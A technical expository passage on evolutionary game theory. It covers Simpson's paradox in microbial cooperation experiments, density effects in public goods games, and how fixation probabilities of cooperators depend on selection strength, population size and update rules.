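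### Bacteria that lose in every group and gain overall

*Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System* (Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler, 2009) reports the best-known experiment in which the cooperators' overall share rises even though their share within each group falls. The experiment used two engineered strains of *Escherichia coli*. Producers release a molecule that switches on antibiotic resistance in every cell it reaches. Non-producers become resistant without making the molecule.

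Chuang and colleagues mixed the strains in 12 proportions, from no producers to only producers, and grew each mixture in the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. Over 21 trials, the share of producers did not rise in any mixture and fell in most. But mixtures that started with more producers grew much larger, and the correlation between the initial share of producers and the final size was 0.988. When the experimenters pooled the ten mixtures that contained both strains, the overall share of producers had risen by 10.5 percentage points on average.

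This is another case of Simpson's paradox, this time caused by growth. In a hypothetical example from the paper, three groups of equal size start with 75%, 50% and 25% producers, and the share of producers falls by five percentage points in each. The groups grow 4.5-fold, 3-fold and 1.5-fold, so the group with the highest share of producers ends up with half of all the cells, and the overall share of producers rises from 50% to 53.3%.

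In a second experiment, Chuang and colleagues diluted a mixture so strongly across 288 wells that only a few cells founded each group. By chance, some groups started with far more producers than others. The researchers then grew the groups in antibiotic, pooled them and repeated the procedure. Over several rounds, producers rose from 10% to more than 95%.

Producers increased here through differential group growth, not through the chance mechanism of Houchmandzadeh and Vallade. Chance made the founding groups differ in their share of producers, but groups with more producers then predictably grew faster. With hundreds of wells, the result hardly depends on luck in any one of them. The chance mechanism also relies on cooperators raising the number of individuals the environment can support, whereas these producers only made their groups grow faster. When Chuang and colleagues let the cultures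 grow until they stopped, groups with 20% and 80% producers reached similar sizes, and Simpson's paradox disappeared.

*Interactions mediated by a public good transiently increase cooperativity* (2018) reports that producers of an iron-scavenging molecule in *Pseudomonas putida* increased across a collection of groups, but only temporarily. The benefit shrinks as the molecule accumulates, and groups with few producers then catch up. The gain lasts only if the groups mix and re-form before this happens.

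The groups must also be small when they form, and the spread of defectors can make them small. In the model of *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* (2017), the population shrinks as defectors spread because less public good is available. With fewer cells to distribute, chance produces more groups that consist entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors. The all-cooperator groups grow larger and restore the population, after which defectors can invade again.

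### When density changes the game

Population density can also affect cooperation by changing how many partners an individual has. In a 2006 model by Christoph Hauert and others, individuals play a public goods game in which the multiplication factor r is constant but the group size n depends on density. As defectors spread, population density falls and groups shrink. Once n falls below r, a cooperator gets back more than it contributes, so cooperators spread and the population recovers. The two types can coexist, although the population may die out if it has too few cooperators.

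In *Cooperation in public goods game does not require assortment*, Károlyi and Scheuring examine a threshold game in which the death rate alone determines density. Individuals occupy some of the sites in a habitat, and a group consists of n randomly chosen sites, some of them empty. Everyone in the group receives a benefit of 1 if at least k of the sites hold cooperators. An empty site contributes nothing, just like a defector, so the number of cooperators per site determines whether cooperating is advantageous.

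One of their examples has groups of six sites, a threshold of three cooperators and a cost of 0.2. Cooperating pays if cooperators occupy between 20% and 63% of all sites. In a large population, this gives:

| Sites occupied | Share of cooperators needed to spread | Share at which the population settles |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 63% |
| 80% | 25% | 79% |
| 60% | 33% | 100% |
| 40% | 49% | 100% |
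| below 20% | cannot spread | 0% |

Thinning the population raises the share of cooperators until only cooperators remain. If it thins further, there are too few individuals to reach the threshold, and cooperation collapses abruptly. Károlyi and Scheuring suggest that a rising share of cooperators in a declining microbial population could therefore be an early warning of collapse. They suggest testing the prediction in the laboratory by lowering microbial density.

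A sparse population helps cooperators once they are established but makes it harder for them to spread from small numbers. Cooperators need a 20% share to spread in a full habitat and a 49% share when 40% of sites are occupied. Károlyi and Scheuring do not calculate fixation probabilities, but the weighted average from the weak-selection condition applies to their game. By that average, a cooperator gains 0.19 from its own act over an invasion in a full habitat and 0.12 in one that is 40% full. Both gains are below the cost of 0.2, so a lone cooperator is at a disadvantage in both habitats, even though a population of cooperators would resist every defector in the sparse one.

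## How the answer depends on selection strength and population size

The negative answer for the prisoner's dilemma holds at any selection strength, because defectors earn more than cooperators however many cooperators there are. Most of the positive answers rely on the weak-selection condition, which uses the cooperators' average payoff advantage over the course of an invasion driven almost entirely by chance. Stronger selection makes it harder for a lone cooperator's descendants to spread past the numbers at which they earn less than defectors.

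### Crossing a barrier under stronger selection

In the five-player game with ω = 1.5, cooperators earn less than defectors while they make up less than 27% of the population, and more above that. If fitness is an exponential function of payoff, the products in the exact formula for ρ_C become sums in an exponent. The defectors' lead, added up from the start of the invasion to a share x and divided by N, is

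V(x) = x − 0.24[(1 + x/2)⁵ − 1].

This accumulated disadvantage rises to 0.058 at the barrier, returns to zero when about half the population cooperates, and is −0.58 at x = 1. For large N,

ρ_C ≈ 1 / (N ∫ exp[wN V(x)] dx), with x running from 0 to 1.

Wang and Durrett (2018), in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, derive this formula for two-player games by letting w shrink in proportion to 1/N. Chalub and Souza (2026), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, extend it to almost any payoffs, including those of multiplayer games, and bound the error. Apart from the factor 1/N, selection strength and population size enter only through their product, wN. In the five-player game, the formula gives:

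| wN | ρ_C relative to the neutral 1/N | ρ_C relative to ρ_D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 18 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 340 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 115,000 |
| 50 | 0.21 | more than a trillion |
| 100 | 0.016 | more than a trillion |

A lone cooperator has an advantage over a neutral newcomer only while wN, the selection strength times the population size, is below 13.7. The advantage therefore holds in populations of up to about 13,700 at w = 0.001 and about 1,300 at w = 0.01. It peaks at 20%, when wN is about 5.

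Stronger selection helps cooperators beyond the barrier but makes the barrier harder to reach. The first effect has a limit, because a group of cooperators that is already almost certain to take over gains little from stronger selection. The second effect has no such limit, and once wN is large, each additional 12 units of wN nearly halve a lone cooperator's chance of taking over relative to a neutral newcomer's. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* notes that a fixation probability can have at most one maximum or minimum as selection strengthens, so the advantage does not return once lost.

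Nowak and colleagues had already found both a lower and an upper limit on the population size at which selection favours tit-for-tat. In a very small population, helping a competitor is too great a disadvantage, and in a very large one, selection against rare cooperators is too strong. They showed that if payoffs and selection strength w are fixed, a newcomer that does worse than the resident strategy while rare has a chance of taking over that falls to zero as N grows. A neutral newcomer's chance, 1/N, also falls to zero, but Sample and Allen prove that the disadvantaged newcomer's chance falls faster.

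This result requires fixed payoffs. Nowak and colleagues also consider a reward for mutual cooperation that grows without limit, while a defector gets nothing from a cooperator. If fitness equals payoff, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over the population then approaches S/(S + P), which can be almost one half however large the population is. The cooperator only has to reproduce once before it dies, because two cooperators earn an enormous payoff from each other.

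A reward that rises by a fixed amount per cooperator is a less extreme case. In the earlier variation on the donation game, where the reward rises by 0.01 per cooperator, increasing the population from 10,000 to a million lowers the barrier from 10% to 1% of the population, but raises the number of cooperators needed to reach it from 1,000 to 10,000. At fixed w, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over therefore still falls below a neutral newcomer's as the population grows, although more slowly than with fixed payoffs.

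### Which positive answers reach furthest

The same formula shows how much selection other games tolerate in a large well-mixed population, with c = 1 in the snowdrift game:

| Game | Where the lead changes sign | ρ_C exceeds 1/N while wN is below |
|---|---|---|
| Five players, ω = 1.5 | Barrier at 27% | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat, ten rounds | Barrier at 6% | 95 |
| Snowdrift, b = 1.4 | Stable mixture at 44% | 69 |
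| Snowdrift, b = 1.5 or more | Stable mixture at 50% or more | No limit |

Tit-for-tat keeps its advantage under stronger selection because its barrier is so low. In the snowdrift game with b = 1.4, cooperators spread easily to 44% of the population, but selection opposes them the rest of the way to fixation. If b is at least 1.5, their early gains outweigh all later losses, so V(x) is never positive and no amount of selection removes the advantage. The advantage is therefore most robust when a cooperator gains enough from its own act. Where benefits only accelerate and a lone cooperator loses, the advantage always disappears in a large enough population.

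Researchers know less about networks. According to Sample and Allen, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues proved in 2015 that calculating fixation probabilities on arbitrary networks without weak selection is PSPACE-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for large networks. The review *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (2026) explains that the exact results treat selection as a small disturbance of neutral drift, which mathematicians had studied before evolutionary game theory existed.

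The evidence is mixed on whether results from weak selection hold under stronger selection. *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (2020) reports that in its examples every qualitative conclusion from weak selection held as selection strengthened, while conclusions based on rare mutation were less robust. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), a review of models beyond the replicator equation, found that as selection weakens, networks affect cooperation less and their effects on stag hunts and snowdrift games become more alike. It concludes that outcomes under weak and strong selection are not comparable. A threshold for cooperation on a network under weak selection may therefore be a poor guide to cooperation on the same network under strong selection.

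### The order of the limits

Theorists often assume both weak selection and a large population, and the result can depend on which assumption they apply first. Sample and Allen compare the two orders for constant payoffs. Apart from ties, the conditions are:

| Condition for | Weak selection first, then large N | Large N first, then weak selection |
|---|---|---|
| ρ_C > 1/N | R + 2S > T + 2P | S > P and R + S ≥ T + P |
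| ρ_C > ρ_D | R + S > T + P | R + S > T + P |

If selection weakens first, wN is close to zero and the one-third law holds. If the population grows first, wN is very large, and a lone cooperator has to earn more than the defectors around it from the start. Tit-for-tat fails however many rounds the game lasts, because it loses the first round to a defector. In the snowdrift game, the benefit needed for ρ_C > 1/N rises from 5c/4 when wN is close to zero to 3c/2 when wN is very large. Above that higher threshold, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over is about w(S − P), whatever the population size. With b = 2, c = 1 and w = 0.01, this is 1%, although in a large population the takeover would take an extremely long time.

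A newcomer with the same advantage at every count is favoured whether the weak-selection or the large-population limit is taken first. Only its fixation probability differs, at about 1/N + s/2 in the first case and s in the second, where s is its relative fitness advantage. The order can change whether a newcomer is favoured only if its advantage changes sign as it spreads, which can happen when payoffs rise with the number of cooperators.

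Sample and Allen point out that the limits can be combined in infinitely many ways, of which these are two extremes. Wang and Durrett's approach, which keeps wN constant as N grows, covers the cases in between. If w shrinks more slowly than 1/N, for example like 1/√N, wN grows without limit and selection eventually outweighs chance.

A real population has one size, N, and one selection strength, w, so a modeller needs to know wN but doesn't need to choose an order of limits. In the five-player game with N = 1,000, a lone cooperator is 8% more likely to take over the population than a neutral newcomer at w = 0.001, but only about a sixtieth as likely at w = 0.1, even though both values of w look small.

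### Update rules that break the one-third law

Even under weak selection, the one-third law depends on how strategies spread. *Universality of weak selection* examines two classes of rules for games with constant payoffs. In pairwise comparison, one individual copies another with a probability g that depends on w times the difference between their payoffs, and the law holds whenever g is positive and has a non-zero slope when payoffs are equal. In the Moran process, fitness is a function f of w times the payoff, and the law holds whenever f has a non-zero slope at zero.

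Under weak selection, rules that meet these requirements differ only in a factor that multiplies w. For pairwise comparison the factor is 2g′(0)/g(0), so payoffs matter more when individuals rarely copy someone equally successful. Under the standard Fermi rule, g(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)), individuals copy someone equally successful half the time and the factor is 1. If they follow a similar curve but copy someone equally successful only 5% of the time, the factor is about 1.9.

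The paper's counterexample replaces the payoff difference in the Fermi rule with its cube. Individuals then hardly respond to small differences but respond strongly to large ones. The slope at zero vanishes, so selection affects ρ_C only through w³. For a coordination game in a large population, the paper's formula implies that a lone newcomer has an advantage when the invasion barrier is below 38%, instead of 33%. The threshold rises because cubing gives more weight to the large payoff differences at the ends of the range than to the small ones near the barrier.

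The one-third law can also fail under a cubic version of the Moran process, f = 1 + (w × payoff)³. Suppose two cooperators earn 1.8 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a mixed pair earns nothing. The barrier is at 36%, so under the one-third law selection should oppose a lone cooperator, but under the cubic rule selection favours it. Adding 10 to every payoff makes selection oppose it again, although the differences between payoffs stay the same. Applying the law therefore requires assuming that reproduction responds roughly in proportion to small differences in payoff.

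Under other rules, individuals copy only those who earn more. The number of cooperators can then never rise while cooperators earn less, so a lone cooperator facing a barrier cannot take over, even by luck. These rules have no weak-selection limit.

Update rules that agree under weak selection begin to give different results as selection strengthens. After rescaling w, all pairwise comparison rules with a non-zero slope give the same ρ_C up to terms in w² and differ only from w³ onwards. Moran processes can differ at w². The Moran process with exponential fitness has the same fixation probabilities as the Fermi rule at every selection strength, so the calculations for the five-player game apply to both.

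### Does the comparison of ρ_C with ρ_D survive stronger selection?

With exponential fitness and two strategies, whether cooperators have a higher fixation probability than defectors (ρ_C > ρ_D) is the same at every positive selection strength w, whatever the payoffs. This is because ρ_C/ρ_D equals e raised to w times the sum of the payoff differences between cooperators and defectors over every possible number of cooperators, so ρ_C is larger whenever that sum is positive.

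If fitness equals 1 − w + w × payoff, the result can reverse as selection strength w increases. Take a stag hunt with R = 4, T = 2.5, P = 2.3 and S = 1. R + S is greater than T + P, so ρ_C exceeds ρ_D under weak selection in a large population. Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues (2006) show in *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation* that when fitness equals payoff, the comparison depends on the average logarithm of each type's payoff. By that criterion, ρ_D exceeds ρ_C in this game, because defectors earn 2.3 times as much as cooperators when cooperators are rare, while cooperators earn only 1.6 times as much as defectors when cooperators are common. The ranking switches at about w = 0.42, according to a calculation for intermediate selection.

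Wu, García and colleagues (2013), in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, examined how often such reversals occur with more strategies. Assuming rare mutations, they ranked strategies by the share of time the whole population spends playing each one, and counted changes in the ranking as selection increased from zero. The population had 30 members and used the Fermi rule. For each number of strategies from two to nine, they drew two million games with random payoffs between pairs of players.

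With three strategies, the ranking of strategies changed at least once as selection strength varied in about a quarter of the games. With four it changed in more than half, and with eight in almost all. It has also been proved that two strategies can swap ranks at intermediate strength even if all strategies are equally common under both very weak and very strong selection, so checking only those two extremes can miss changes in rank.

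Random payoffs do not represent any particular biological game, so these frequencies do not estimate how often results from weak selection would be misleading in nature. Wu and colleagues also give an example about cooperation, in which groups of five from a population of 100 play a public goods game with a multiplication factor of 3. The population includes cooperators, defectors and punishers, who contribute and also give up 0.3 of their own payoff to reduce a defector's by 1. Punishers are the most common type under weak selection, but defectors are the most common under moderate selection.

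*Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) reports a similar dependence in a game with four strategies, some of which involve costless messages before play. In a well-mixed finite population, the messages sustain cooperation only if selection is weak.

With only two strategies, their ranking is less likely to change with selection strength, but it still can. Wu and colleagues show that it can change in a three-player game when the Fermi rule is replaced with a very similar S-shaped curve. In two-player games with constant payoffs, the ranking stays the same under any imitation rule of the kind they study. When payoffs rise with the number of cooperators, the ranking can change as it does in multiplayer games, because the payoff difference between the strategies can also be a nonlinear function of the number of cooperators.

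### When to use which test

The condition ρ_C > 1/N concerns whether cooperation can start in a population of defectors, while ρ_C > ρ_D concerns whether a population of all cooperators or all defectors lasts longer when mutants keep appearing. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures* describes the two criteria as distinct and complementary.

In the five-player game at wN = 20, a lone cooperator is 20% less likely to take over than a neutral newcomer. But a lone defector among cooperators is about 115,000 times less likely to take over than that lone cooperator. In the long run, the population will therefore cooperate almost all the time, even though selection opposes a lone cooperator taking over.

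The time cooperation needs to take over depends on ρ_C. In a population of 2,000 with w = 0.01, it takes about 2,500 cooperating mutants on average before one of them takes over. In a population of 10,000 with the same w, it takes about 620,000. If one birth in a million produces such a mutant, that is 62 million generations. From comparing ρ_C with ρ_D, we would predict cooperation in both populations, but in the second it might never take over in the lifetime of the species.

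If both kinds of mutant appear equally often, the share of time spent in full cooperation approaches ρ_C/(ρ_C + ρ_D) as mutations become rare. Fudenberg and colleagues generalise this by multiplying each fixation probability by the rate at which its type of mutant appears. At wN = 10 in the five-player game, ρ_C is about 340 times ρ_D, so the population would still spend 77% of the time in full cooperation if defecting mutants appeared 100 times as often as cooperating ones. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) recommends a further correction when the two kinds of mutant tend to appear in different places in a structured population, and compares the time spent in each state with its neutral value.

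Mutations also have to be rare enough for one invasion to end before the next begins. An abstract published by the DPG, the German Physical Society, gives bounds for imitation processes at any selection strength. In most games, a mutation rate below 1/(N ln N) is enough, which is about 0.2% for a population of 100. In games with a stable mixture, such as the snowdrift game, the rate has to be below e^(−N)/√N. For a population of 100, that is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, which is lower than the mutation rate of any organism.

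For two-player games with constant payoffs, a more general result replaces this requirement. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, proved that cooperators are more common than defectors on average if

R(N − 2) + SN > TN + P(N − 2).

This holds at any mutation rate and any selection strength, for a wide class of processes. This average abundance is the quantity to report for a snowdrift population, because mutants keep reappearing long before either type can take over.

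Whether cooperators can become established in such a mixture depends on whether a lone cooperator earns more than the defectors around it, which neither fixation test measures. *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process in evolutionary games with two strategies* (2018) classifies games by this comparison for each type and by whether each type's fixation probability exceeds 1/N. Only eight of the 16 combinations of answers can occur, but passing one comparison does not in general settle the others, so a modeller should say which one a claim that selection "favours" cooperation refers to.

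### What to measure in a real population

Experimenters often don't need to measure the selection strength w separately from the payoffs. With exponential fitness, the formula depends only on w times the cooperators' payoff advantage, which equals the difference between the logarithms of the two types' reproduction rates. An experimenter can estimate this product without assigning payoffs to any act, by growing both types together at several known shares and recording how quickly the shares change.

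If people imitate one another according to the Fermi rule, the logarithm of the odds of copying someone equals the selection strength w times the difference between that person's payoff and one's own. Researchers can therefore estimate w by recording payoffs and how often people copy one another. *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (2014) reports that experiments suggest w might be low in humans, although it was unclear how far people's changes of strategy depart from random.

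The weak-selection formulas require N times the difference in reproduction to be small, so a small w alone does not justify them. Hauert and McAvoy, among others, argue that a game is one of many influences on an organism's success, but this argument supports only a small w. N here is the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population in which chance would be equally strong. It can be far smaller than the number of individuals if a few of them produce most of the offspring.

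*Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* notes that the usual ways of converting payoffs into reproduction are equivalent only under weak selection. When selection is stronger, an experiment should therefore measure reproduction directly at each share of cooperators.

The product wN also determines which shares of cooperators need the most careful payoff measurements. When wN is small, payoffs at every share affect a lone cooperator's chance of taking over, with a weight that falls steadily as cooperators become more common. When wN is large and there is a barrier, that chance depends almost entirely on the payoffs below the barrier, and errors in those payoffs compound. If an experimenter underestimates the defectors' lead by 0.01 at every share in the five-player game, the estimate of ρ_C is about 30% too high at wN = 100 and about 15 times the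 true value at wN = 1,000.
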